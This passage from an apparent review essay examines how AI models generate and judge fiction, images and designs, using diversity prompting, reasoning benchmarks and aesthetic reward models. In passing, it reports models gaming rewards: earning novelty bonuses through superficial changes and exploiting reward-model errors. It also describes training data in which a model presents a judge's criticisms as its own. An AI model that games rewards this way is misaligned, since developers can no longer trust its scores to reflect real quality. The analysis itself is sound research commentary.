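To get more varied outputs, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. A model that always gives its most likely answer will tell the same joke every time it is asked for one. When it is asked for five, its most likely answer is a list, and a typical list contains different jokes. The table shows embedding-based diversity and readers' ratings of how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

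| Request | Poems: measured, rated | Stories: measured, rated | Jokes: measured, rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4%, 1.90 | 22.2%, 2.74 | 30.0%, 1.83 |
| Five at once | 18.3%, 2.07 | 29.6%, 2.76 | 58.8%, 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9%, 2.39 | 34.7%, 3.06 | 62.5%, 3.01 |

Most of the gain for jokes came from simply asking for five, but readers noticed a difference in stories only when the request mentioned probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities worked about as well as asking for a long list, or slightly worse. However, it tested questions with many possible answers, not fiction.

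The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality scores by about 4 points out of 100 for smaller models and 3 for larger ones. Having the model reason first, or spreading the request over several turns, removed nearly all of this loss, and larger models improved. Asking for too many pieces at once also lowered quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the pieces, so human readers might find a larger or smaller loss.

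It is also unclear how much the stories themselves change. Direct requests for a story about a bear produced three old bears ambling through a forest, while verbalized sampling produced a star spirit, a maze of glass trees and a tax accountant in Seattle called Bernard. The settings are very different, but embeddings can't show whether the plots differ as much. Thennal D K and Hatzel, who did compare plots, tried a related remedy. They gave each model all the earlier stories by the models in its group and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much closer to one another than to human stories.

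### Changing the sampling or the training

Users can also raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the next word fragment. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A higher temperature has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next fragment. If one opening word has a probability of 99 per cent and another has 1 per cent, a temperature of 1.5 changes them only to about 96 and 4 per cent.

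In Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced self-similarity from 99 to 77 per cent in the OLMo model trained only on demonstrations, but had little effect on the versions trained further. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which excludes words that are too unlikely compared with the most likely word. Without such a safeguard, high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. With these settings, 61 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

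Developers can instead reward varied responses during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps rare responses if they are good, another that gives unique answers more weight, and a third that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training a model with markers that steer it towards different kinds of response, so that users can choose to get variety.

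Rewarding a model for writing stories that differ from one another can lower their quality, and the size of the reward determines by how much. If a story can earn up to 2 points for being unlike the others in its batch, it can beat a story that is almost 2 points better. For example, a story that deserves 6.5 and resembles none of the others gets 8.5, which beats a story that deserves 8 but earns no bonus because it resembles the rest. The model may also earn the bonus through superficial changes, such as moving the same plot from a forest to a space station. The stories in a batch can also differ from one another while each repeats an old cliché, so a developer who wants originality also has to compare them with what people have already written.

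## Does extended reasoning help with writing and judging?

Many recent models use extended reasoning, which means writing a long chain of thought before answering. It has made them far better at mathematics but only slightly better at writing, and their stories are hardly more varied. Training a model to revise its own drafts has raised its writing scores more than turning on reasoning has. Findings conflict on whether reasoning helps models judge writing, partly because few experiments compare the same judge with and without it.

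### Big gains in mathematics, small ones in writing

*R2-Write* compares models' scores with and without extended reasoning. HelloBench and WritingBench both cover many kinds of writing and use a model as the judge. MATH-500 and AIME 2025 contain competition math problems.

| Model | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
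| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

In relative terms, reasoning raised WritingBench scores by 0.3 to 1.2 per cent and AIME scores by 99 to 222 per cent. Only the Qwen3-8B row compares the same model with and without reasoning. The other rows each compare two separately trained models, so they may also reflect other differences in training. Relative gains can look large when the starting score is low, so a fairer measure is how much of the gap to a perfect score reasoning closed. For Qwen3-8B, it closed about 73 per cent of the gap on MATH-500 and 2 per cent on WritingBench.

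The limited evidence from human readers also suggests a small effect. The students who compared stories for psychological depth only slightly preferred stories by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 over those by older or less reasoning-focused models. In Lech Mazur's ranking, which uses model judges, changing GPT-5.4's reasoning setting also mattered less than changing the model.

*R2-Write* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the steps in the models' reasoning. In mathematics, checking results and abandoning failed approaches helped the models a lot in reaching correct answers. When writing, the models mostly divided the task into parts and rarely checked their work or backtracked.

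### Teaching a model to revise

A model can notice that it has repeated itself, missed an instruction or contradicted an earlier paragraph, even though no check can determine whether a story is moving. The researchers therefore built examples of reasoning that include corrections of such mistakes.

To create a training example, a writing model drafts an answer, and a judge model scores the draft against a rubric and lists its faults. The writing model then restates the criticism as if it had spotted the faults itself, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revises the draft. If the new version scores higher, the program keeps it, and the cycle can run up to three times. The training example includes the first draft and the self-criticisms as reasoning and the last version as the answer.

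The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples and then used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each new answer with a good reference answer and gave it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also marked every self-criticism. A criticism earned +1 if it found a real problem, proposed a suitable fix and led to that fix in the final answer. Otherwise it earned −1. A losing answer got a reward of 0, and any other answer got:

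reward = 0.25 × comparison result + 0.75 × average mark for self-criticism

An answer that tied with the reference and criticised itself well throughout would get about 0.88. One that won but made sound criticisms only half the time would get 0.25. A winning answer with no sound criticisms would get −0.5, which is worse than losing. On WritingBench, this scheme worked slightly better than rewarding the comparison alone, even though it seems odd to reward a writing model more for revising well than for writing well.

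| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers, without any reasoning | 76.7 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's ordinary reasoning and answers | 78.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers with self-criticism | 80.7 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the comparison | 82.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on comparison and self-criticism | 83.8 |

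The full recipe gained 12 points. Training on the revised answers alone gained nearly five, so a good part of the improvement came from better examples of finished work. Adding the self-criticism gained another four. But copying a larger model's ordinary reasoning came within two points of the version with self-criticism, so self-criticism had only a modest advantage over ordinary reasoning.

The paper's worked example of creative writing is a plan for a shopping centre's eighth anniversary. The model moves a light show that overlaps with a celebrity appearance in the same plaza, raises the celebrities' fees from 40,000 to 60,000 yuan, and adds targets for visitor numbers. The plan's average mark rises from 6.6 to 9.4 out of 10. These corrections are useful, and similar ones could help a short story with a muddled timeline. But an event planner's concerns are very different from a poet's,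 and a high WritingBench score doesn't show that reasoning has improved a model's prose style.

Models also did the grading throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the rewards, and a judge trained by WritingBench's makers marked the test. On HelloBench, judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full recipe raised the score from 71.8 to 82.0, so the model had learned more than DeepSeek's quirks. It may still have learned what model judges in general tend to respond to, such as completeness and added detail. Three human experts reviewed the judges' marks for 100 answers and agreed with about 90 per cent of them. But they saw each mark and its justification before deciding, which makes agreement easier, and the answers came from a different model, before this training. The check is therefore weak evidence of whether readers would prefer the trained model's writing.

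### Reconstructing a writer's thoughts

Writers rarely record their thoughts as they work, though these might be better training material than a judge model's complaints. *COIG-Writer* (2025) tried to reconstruct such thoughts from finished work. A hundred university students, after eight hours of training, studied Chinese texts in 51 genres. For each text, they wrote a request that could have inspired it and an account of the decisions that could have led from the request to the text. The decisions covered structure, narrative voice, cultural references, plot and revision. After expert review, the collection had 1,665 texts, with an average of 1,089 characters of reasoning per text.

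The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on this collection together with 20,000 general examples, half Chinese and half English. In a blind comparison, four graduate evaluators compared its writing with that of a model trained on the general examples alone. They preferred the model trained on the reconstructed thoughts for 62.7 per cent of 204 Chinese requests. For 353 English requests, they preferred it 46.5 per cent of the time, which is too close to half to show a difference. A model trained only on the 1,665 texts did badly in both languages and answered 12 per cent of the English requests in Chinese.

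The result for Chinese is encouraging because people did the judging. But the successful model had also seen 1,665 extra pieces of good Chinese writing. Testing whether the thoughts helped would require training another model on the same pieces without the thoughts, and none of the five training runs did this. *R2-Write* included a comparison of this kind, in which training on the finished texts alone produced a large share of the gain.

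It is also doubtful that these accounts closely resemble real writers' thoughts. A student who knows how a story ends can easily explain why each choice led there. The quality checks required every step to follow logically from earlier ones, so they might have rejected an account in which the writer abandoned a narrator or tried three endings that failed. A model trained on such accounts learns to plan as if the right choice were always obvious, and *R2-Write* found that models already plan readily and rarely go back.

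### Why a proof rewards thinking more than a story does

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a mathematical account of when reasoning helps. They treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. They argue that the error of a direct choice grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. A chain of thought replaces one large choice with n smaller ones, each with m options. If each chain leads to a different answer, N equals m^n, and the errors compare as follows:

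direct answer: N^(2/d)

answer after n steps: n × m^(2/d)

Suppose d is 4 and there are 10,000 possible answers. A direct choice has an error of 100 in arbitrary units. Four steps with ten options each have a total error of 4 × √10, or about 13. Using 20 steps raises the error to about 25, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. If there are only four possible answers, a direct choice has an error of 2, and two steps with two options each have an error of 2.8. These figures are upper limits, not exact failure rates, but they suggest that reasoning up to a certain length helps when there are many possible answers and can hurt when there are few. When Nadgir and colleagues varied the instructions to Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, the model made the fewest mistakes with reasoning chains of intermediate length.

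The argument assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the model can identify sensible next steps. Nadgir and colleagues warn that the argument may not apply to creative writing, where a vast number of answers are acceptable. Setting a story in a hospital rules out many other stories, but it doesn't bring the writer closer to a single correct one. The writer also can't check that choice the way a mathematician checks a solution by putting it back into the equation.

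Some choices in creative writing have few acceptable answers. In a mystery, the murderer must have been able to reach the house that night, and a sonnet's last word may have to rhyme with "stone". Reasoning should help most with these choices. It should therefore help more with long, heavily plotted fiction than with a paragraph of description, although the experiments here don't test that.

Reasoning is likely to help a judge only if the intermediate steps provide good evidence about the verdict. The number of possible answers is not enough to predict whether it will help. Taken literally, the theory implies that a judge comparing two stories should choose at once, because there are only two possible answers. But "Is this proof valid?" also has two answers, and working through the proof obviously helps, because checking each step provides evidence about whether the proof is valid. A judge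 reading a poem can correctly count the images, identify the metre and explain the title without getting any closer to knowing whether the poem is good.

### Reward models that reason first

*Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of responses. It seems to provide strong evidence that reasoning helps. Two creative writing instructors outlined requests in 51 categories, including meeting minutes and product manuals as well as poetry and fiction. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every request, and evaluators marked them from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The benchmark includes a pair if at least two of three evaluators agreed on which response was better and the marks differed by at least one point.

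The table shows how often seven reward models agreed with the evaluators. The last column covers English fiction alone.

| Reward model | Reasons first? | English | Chinese | English fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% | 33.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
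| RM-R1-DeepSeek-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% | 89.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 81.8 per cent for reward models that reason is one model's score in one language. Averaged over both languages, the three models that reason scored 64.6 per cent and the four that don't scored 52.7. That difference is sizeable, but the two reasoning models with 7 billion weights, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and RM-R1-DeepSeek-7B, differ by 25 points in English. Reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation for the Qwen model's high score. RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason, also did as well in English as the reasoning model with 14 billion weights.

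The comparison also somewhat favours reasoning, because AceMath was built to score mathematics and could be expected to fail on fiction. Its English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error in the paper.

Scores varied widely between genres. Skywork-Gemma agreed with the evaluators on 22 per cent of English scripts and 82 per cent of Chinese poems, while the best reasoning model ranged from 56 per cent on Chinese promotional writing to 92 per cent on English poetry. The researchers conclude that models have learned fragile rules for particular genres. Some of this variation is probably chance. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has only 11 pairs, and random guessing would typically score about 15 points above or below 50 per cent. English scripts seem to have 23 pairs.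 Thirteen of the 14 general-purpose judges scored below 50 per cent on them, so either those judges have similar preferences that differ from the evaluators', or the 23 pairs were unusual.

Extended reasoning did not clearly help the general-purpose judges. Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning agreed with the evaluators on 61.0 per cent of English pairs and OpenAI's o3 on 48.1 per cent, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, without extended reasoning, agreed on 68.7 per cent. Across the 14 judges, the correlation between reasoning and accuracy was 0.08. These models differ in many other ways, and the prompt asked all of them to justify their choices, so those without extended reasoning may still have reasoned a little. The paper suggests in one place that modelling taste may require intermediate reasoning and in another that explicit reasoning is "no panacea".

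### The same judge with and without reasons

*LitBench* provides a cleaner test, in which models were trained on the same pairs of Reddit stories in two ways. Some answered only "A" or "B", while others first wrote out reasons, which they had learned to do from examples by GPT-4.1. The best letter-only judge matched the votes about 78 per cent of the time, and adding reasons lowered the figure to 72. Judges that gave reasons improved as the models grew, reaching 74 per cent. Letter-only judges barely improved with size, so one with about one billion weights could do nearly as well as a much larger one.

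Accuracy may have fallen because the judge learned to reason from GPT-4.1 and picked up its preferences too. GPT-4.1, without special training, agreed with the Reddit votes 70.2 per cent of the time, close to the judge's 72 per cent. The researchers instead suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgements of stories. They also found that judges' verdicts were correct about 15 percentage points more often when the explanation discussed plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

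Explanations did seem to help the judges trained on screenwriters' choices and on professional writers' edits, perhaps because experts' choices or sample explanations guided what those judges learned to write. Both judges also learned from fewer than 1,500 pairs, while *LitBench* had nearly 44,000.

Explanations may therefore be most useful when verdicts are scarce. A few hundred verdicts fit many possible standards, and a good explanation can rule some of them out. With tens of thousands of verdicts, the judge can learn the standard from them alone, and a mediocre explanation makes it harder to learn. This is a guess from three dissimilar studies, but a developer could test it by training judges on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, with and without explanations.

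### Following the shape of a story

A judge of a whole novel has to understand how its events fit together. *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with chapters of classic English fiction about 10,000 tokens long. Given a chapter with its events marked, the model must decide whether each event advances the plot, elaborates on something or pauses the action, and which other event it depends on. In the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the White Rabbit running past advances the plot, the sister's reading is an elaboration, and Alice's thought about books without pictures is a pause.

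The results cover ten models, each with and without extended reasoning. On a combined score from 0 to 1, five improved with reasoning and five got worse, for an average gain of about 0.01. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.42 to 0.52, the best result of all, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.20 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.40 to 0.26. Lu and colleagues think reasoning may make a model focus more on cause and effect and less on pacing and tension.

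Some of the changes in score are too large for that explanation. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for linking events rose from 0.05 to 0.68, while its score for classifying them fell from 0.30 to 0.24. A model that can summarise *Alice* probably has some idea which events belong together, so without reasoning GPT-5.1 may have misunderstood the rules for drawing links. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.73 for linking. The human annotators' agreement was only 0.49 on the events' roles, against 0.76 on the links, so the correct answers are themselves uncertain. The test shows that reasoning can change how a model analyses a story, but it is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model a better or worse reader.

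### Strawberry jam

People can also judge worse when they have to give reasons. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and their preferences matched the experts' less well than those of students who only gave ratings. The proposed explanation, summarised in JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, is that searching for reasons drew the students' attention to features that were easy to notice but had little to do with quality. For example, a student might find a jam's chunkiness easier to describe than its flavour, and so start to rate the jam on its chunkiness.

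A model judge could make the same mistake with a story. It is easier to write about the number of metaphors or the neatness of an ending than about a narrator's voice, so a written analysis may give those features too much weight. This would fit the fall in accuracy that *LitBench* found. The jam study was small, however, and its college students were quite unlike editors, who have spent years learning which reasons matter. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also acknowledge that a change of mind after reflection isn't necessarily harmful, because the new opinion may be better informed. They argue that reflection can do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences without it. That argument applies less to an untrained model judge that prefers machine-written stories to a Nobel laureate's.

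There is some direct evidence that models and people share this weakness. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a chain of thought makes models worse at recognising faces, learning an artificial grammar and learning a concept from examples, all tasks on which verbal thinking also hurts people. Learning a concept from examples is similar to learning an editor's taste from a few of their choices.

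Reasoning helps with some judgements that are hard to put into words and hurts others. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant when the literal meaning was misleading, but hurt on some trick questions where their first answer had been right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that limiting its length helped. A judge of fiction might therefore benefit from reasoning briefly about what a character's remark implies, but might still do better choosing between two stories without explaining why.

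In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, 243 students considered college courses, and the researchers compared their preferences with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, while others rated every course on every attribute, much as a model judge fills in a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. A developer could run a similar experiment by having a model judge compare the same stories in three ways: with a bare choice, with a free explanation first, and with a mark for every item on a rubric. The developer could then check which method best matched expert verdicts on those stories, though the best method might differ between a sonnet and a detective novel.

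## How do vision models learn which images people find beautiful?

People can judge a picture in seconds, so researchers have collected millions of judgements about images, far more than about stories. If models judge fiction badly because expert judgements are scarce, image models should show how much a large supply of non-expert judgements can help.

### Two hundred votes per photograph

Much of this research relies on AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a collection of about 255,000 photographs that computer vision researchers assembled in 2012. The photographs come from DPChallenge, a website where amateur photographers enter themed contests and score one another's entries from 1 to 10. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210, according to *ILGNet* (2016).

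A single vote typically differs from a photograph's average by about 1.4 points, so 210 votes leave the average uncertain by only about 0.1. Early models used these averages only to sort photographs into good and bad, with a cut-off of 5. About 71 per cent of AVA's photographs are above the cut-off, so a program that called every photograph good would be right that often.

Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose every voter gives one photograph a 5, while half the voters give another a 2 and the other half give it an 8. Both average 5, but only the second has admirers. Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, trained a network to predict the share of voters who would give each score. The training program penalises it by:

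penalty = √(sum of (C(k) − P(k))² for k from 1 to 10, divided by 10)

C(k) is the share of voters who gave a score of k or less, and P(k) is the network's prediction of that share. The formula is a version of the earth mover's distance, named after the work of moving one heap of earth into the shape of another. If the network predicted that every voter would give the second photograph a 5, its cumulative shares would be off by 0.5 at each score from 2 to 7. The penalty would be √(6 × 0.25 / 10), or about 0.39, whereas a network trained only on averages would get no penalty for the same prediction.

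The formula also accounts for the order of the scores. If every vote is a 5, predicting all 6s gives a loss of 0.32, and predicting all 9s gives a loss of 0.63.

Talebi and Milanfar note that photographs whose ratings vary widely tend to be unconventional. Predicting this spread could therefore help a developer find unconventional pictures that ranking by average rating would miss, although their network predicted the spread less well than it predicted the average.

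### Learning from people who generate images

Image generators provided a new source of human judgements, usually choices between two pictures made from the same prompt. Researchers use these choices to train reward models, much as they do for text.

For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators ranked images for 8,878 prompts, which produced about 137,000 comparisons. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app in which a user types a prompt and picks one of two images, and the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. They trained a reward model called PickScore on about 584,000 of these choices by 4,375 people. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons, most of them from panels of 9 to 19 annotators and the rest from users of the image generator Midjourney.

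The table shows how often each model predicted the human choice in three test sets. On Pick-a-Pic, where ties earn half marks, random guessing scores 56.8. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in the first row, learned partly from AVA's average ratings.

| Model | ImageReward's test | Pick-a-Pic's test | HPSv3's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
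| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 76.9 |

AVA's precise averages did not help predict which images Pick-a-Pic's users would choose. The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score can't reflect whether a picture shows what the user asked for. ImageReward also did much worse on HPSv3's test than on its own, so a model trained on one group's choices may predict another group's poorly.

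When Xu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000, accuracy rose only from 63.1 to 65.1 per cent. The choice of base model mattered far more. Ma and colleagues trained three base models on the same comparisons, and accuracy on their own test ranged from 63.5 per cent with CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, to 76.9 per cent with a vision-language model of 7 billion weights. This fits the idea that training on verdicts mostly selects among standards a model has already learned.

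The scores look better when compared with how often people agree with each other. ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another on 65 per cent of pairs, and the model agreed with them about as often. The model still had room to improve, because by the formula used earlier for expert readers, a perfect predictor of the annotators' common verdict would match a single annotator about 78 per cent of the time.

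Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because their human judges predicted users' choices only 68 per cent of the time. Those judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what each user had hoped to see. PickScore guessed a stranger's choice slightly better than another stranger could, which is useful but isn't the same as having better taste.

### How a score steers a generator

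The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. When Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, people preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71 per cent of the time.

Generating dozens of pictures to keep one is wasteful, so Xu and colleagues changed the generator. It turned random noise into a picture in 40 steps, and ImageReward's scores could separate promising pictures from poor ones after about 30. Their method stops at a random late step, estimates the finished picture and scores it. It then works backwards through the calculation to find which changes to the generator's weights would raise the score. The method also includes some ordinary training on captioned images, to stop the generator from fitting ImageReward too closely.

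A third method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise until the finished image scores higher. All three methods can exploit a reward model's mistakes, as reinforcement learning does with stories. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to refine images over several rounds, the colours became oversaturated.

### Prettier faces

Steering also tends to make faces more attractive. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Between two real faces, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only image quality. But they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

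The researchers then edited 40 facial features, such as hair colour and face shape, one at a time. Of these, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of four of the five preference-trained models they tested, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). The exception, ImageReward, had a weaker bias, perhaps because its annotators had been told to judge images on fidelity and on how well they matched the prompt.

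In one test, the researchers asked a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise using HPSv2.1, the reward model that preceded HPSv3. This was supposed to make the pictures match the prompt better, but it made them match worse. Another model's estimate of the faces' attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In separate experiments, fine-tuning generators with reward models made the faces they produced younger and more feminine.

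Some of this apparent bias could come from image quality. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that four scorers, including PickScore and ImageReward, favour fidelity rather than particular demographic groups. But HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in real photographs, where editing errors can't be the cause. Better lighting in attractive people's portraits might still explain part of that correlation.

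The uniform style extends beyond faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked generators for deliberately ugly or unsettling pictures. When one prompt called for a noisy, badly lit image, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the instructions and 11.56 to a conventional one that ignored them. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15. These are selected examples, but a model that lowers an image's score for following the artist's instructions is a poor guide to art.

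HPSv3's training data may have encouraged this, because a model trained on a million comparisons chosen for agreement learns what almost everyone likes. Of the pairs that panels judged, the researchers kept only those with more than 95 per cent agreement. This removes many careless labels, but Guo and colleagues point out that it also removes the disagreements in which unconventional tastes would appear.

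### Learning one viewer's taste

Personalised models are meant to predict how one viewer's ratings differ from the average. To train them, researchers need to know who gave each rating. One dataset, PARA, contains 438 people's ratings of more than 30,000 images and records the raters' personalities and artistic experience, according to *Scaling Up Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Task Vector Customization* (2024).

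A newer method needs surprisingly few choices from each person. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, had a vision-language model label 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style and mood. They compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained an evaluator to score any image on each. A viewer's overall score for an image is then:

score = sum over the 50 dimensions of (shared weight + personal departure) × image's score on that dimension

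Suppose one dimension measures colour saturation and has a shared weight of 1. If two pictures are identical except that one is a unit more saturated, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a typical viewer will choose the more saturated one 73 per cent of the time. If a viewer's personal departure from the shared weight is −1.5, their weight is −0.5 and the probability falls to 38 per cent. Training penalises large departures, so the weights for a viewer with few recorded choices stay close to the average.

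The researchers tested the method on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 of each user's choices. Personal weights predicted about 77 per cent of these choices, compared with about 70 per cent for shared weights. For users with only 11 to 20 training pairs, accuracy rose by at least 5.5 percentage points.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach a model one art director's taste in an afternoon, but the method first needs tens of thousands of choices from other people to build its dimensions. If she cares about something that none of the 50 dimensions captures, the model can't learn it from more of her choices. The test may also have been too easy. Pick-a-Pic keeps a winning image on screen for the next comparison, so the same image could appear in both a user's training pairs and the pairs held back for testing.

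Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to steer an image generator. The steered images won 63 per cent of comparisons with ordinary ones, but GPT-5.5 judged them instead of the users, using a profile inferred from ten of each user's choices.

### Critics who hardly need the photograph

Photographers also want to know what to fix, so a trained judge has to do more than give scores. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) compared critiques by nine multimodal models, which accept both images and text, with critiques by people on the Reddit forum r/photocritique. The researchers collected 1,227 photographs, each with three well-liked human critiques, and had every model write three critiques of each photograph.

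The models scored as high as people or higher on one measure, which used embeddings to calculate each critique's similarity to the closest human critique. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.65, while the human critiques averaged 0.51 when compared with one another. When GPT-5.5 saw only the title and the photographer's description, without the photograph, it still scored 0.58, above the human average.

Measures based on wording were just as easy to shift. Asking one model for much shorter critiques raised its word overlap with the human ones from 0.10 to 0.16, slightly above the human figure of 0.15. Two people rated the similarity of 150 pairs of human and model critiques at an average of 2.6 out of 5, between "mostly different" and "half similar".

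The human critiques averaged 54 words, while the models wrote 101 to 151 when told to write 50 to 150. People were also more selective:

| Subject | Human critiques that mention it | GPT-5.5 critiques that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 48% | 99% |
| Lighting | 23% | 78% |
| Mood | 11% | 64% |

The researchers counted these mentions with keyword lists, which miss more mentions in short, informal critiques, so the real gaps are probably smaller. Models became somewhat more selective when told to write 30 to 60 words, but they still covered most subjects far more often than people did.

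The models' three critiques of a photograph also repeated the same points, while the human critics raised different ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the human critiques usually came from three different people, but a photographer who wants varied advice would still do better with the forum.

A model's critique can differ from a person's without being worse. Four model judges, including Claude Opus 5, preferred GPT-5.5's critiques to the human ones in 85 to 99 per cent of pairs, and in 75 to 93 per cent under the shorter limit. The judges disagreed widely about two small models, whose critiques GPT-4o preferred in 73 to 81 per cent of pairs and Claude Opus 5 in only 9 to 11 per cent. Strong models can at least name a photograph's defect and answer the photographer's question, while smaller ones tend to praise likely flaws as deliberate choices. The obvious next test is to ask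 photographers which critique helped them take a better picture.

### Cortès above Picasso

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor shows what can happen when developers use crowd averages as a general standard of quality. It helped select training images for early versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, so its preferences could shape a generator before any reward model did. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, used it to score about 81,000 works, mostly modern paintings. They counted those that reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality:

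| Artist | Works scored | Works at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted Parisian street scenes, which many people would happily hang at home. The predictor learned to estimate how much people like an image, and its ranking may be roughly right by that measure. It is much less useful for judging which pictures are original or important.

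No crowd voted on these paintings, however, so the ranking may reflect the predictor as much as public taste. About 60 per cent of its training images were AVA photographs, and most of the rest were AI-generated pictures with about one rating each. It was also trained on AVA's average ratings without the contest themes that voters judged against.

Crowds and professionals overlap in taste, though HPSv3 selected annotators who already shared much of professional artists' taste. Annotators first had to match the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images. Someone who agreed with the artists 70 per cent of the time would have only about a 24 per cent chance of passing.

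Crowd averages are therefore a reasonable substitute for trained judgement when one picture has a plain fault, such as a distorted hand, but a poor one when both pictures are competent and one takes a risk. A picture that half the voters love gets the same average score as one that bores everybody. A developer with AVA's full set of votes could find the pictures that divided voters. If three experts each spent a minute on every photograph in the most divisive 1 per cent, the work would take about 128 hours and cost roughly $6,400 at $50 an hour.

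## Can models judge graphic and interface design?

Design falls between mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and fiction, where it can check almost nothing that matters. A program can measure whether a caption is dark enough to read, but not whether a home page looks stylish. The best models usually notice when something is wrong with a page and can often fix it. They are much worse at predicting which of two competently designed screens a particular person will prefer.

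### Rules a program can check

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, worked with senior designers to write down the rules of good interface design, many of them exact enough for a program to check. One comes from the web's accessibility standard and sets a minimum contrast between ordinary text and its background:

(lighter luminance + 0.05) / (darker luminance + 0.05) ≥ 4.5

Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Grey text with a luminance of 0.18 on a white page has a contrast of 1.05/0.23, or about 4.6, and passes. At 0.20 the contrast is 4.2, and the text fails.
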